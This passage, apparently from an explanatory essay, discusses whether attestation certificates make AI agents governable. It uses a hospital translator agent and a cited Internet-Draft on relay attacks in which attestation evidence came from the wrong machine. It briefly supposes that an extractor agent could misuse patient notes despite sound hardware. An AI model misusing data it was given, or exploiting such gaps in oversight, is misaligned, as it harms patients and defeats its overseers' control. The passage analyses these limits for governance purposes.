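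Sardar and colleagues, in the Internet-Draft that lists the relay flaws, warn that evidence of an agent's technical state "should not be equated with governability". In their view, governability also depends on whether the agent's identity, authority and permissions still fit the intended interaction, whether someone can attribute responsibility for its actions, and whether meaningful intervention remains possible.

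The certificate meets these conditions unevenly. It shows what the translator may do. The hospital can stop the translator by letting its permission expire, but can't correct it if it keeps confusing two drug names. The signatures identify the company that ran each agent, but a court or a contract has to decide who is liable. The certificate doesn't show whether the translator's work still serves the study.

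The draft bases its warning on attacks in which evidence came from the wrong machine. A better protocol could prevent those attacks, so they are fairly weak support for such a general claim. The heart study gives a stronger reason, because the extractor could misuse the notes even if the hardware and the protocol worked perfectly. The hospital could reasonably give the translator a small batch of notes on the basis of a valid certificate, but it would still need someone who reads Portuguese to check some of the translations.
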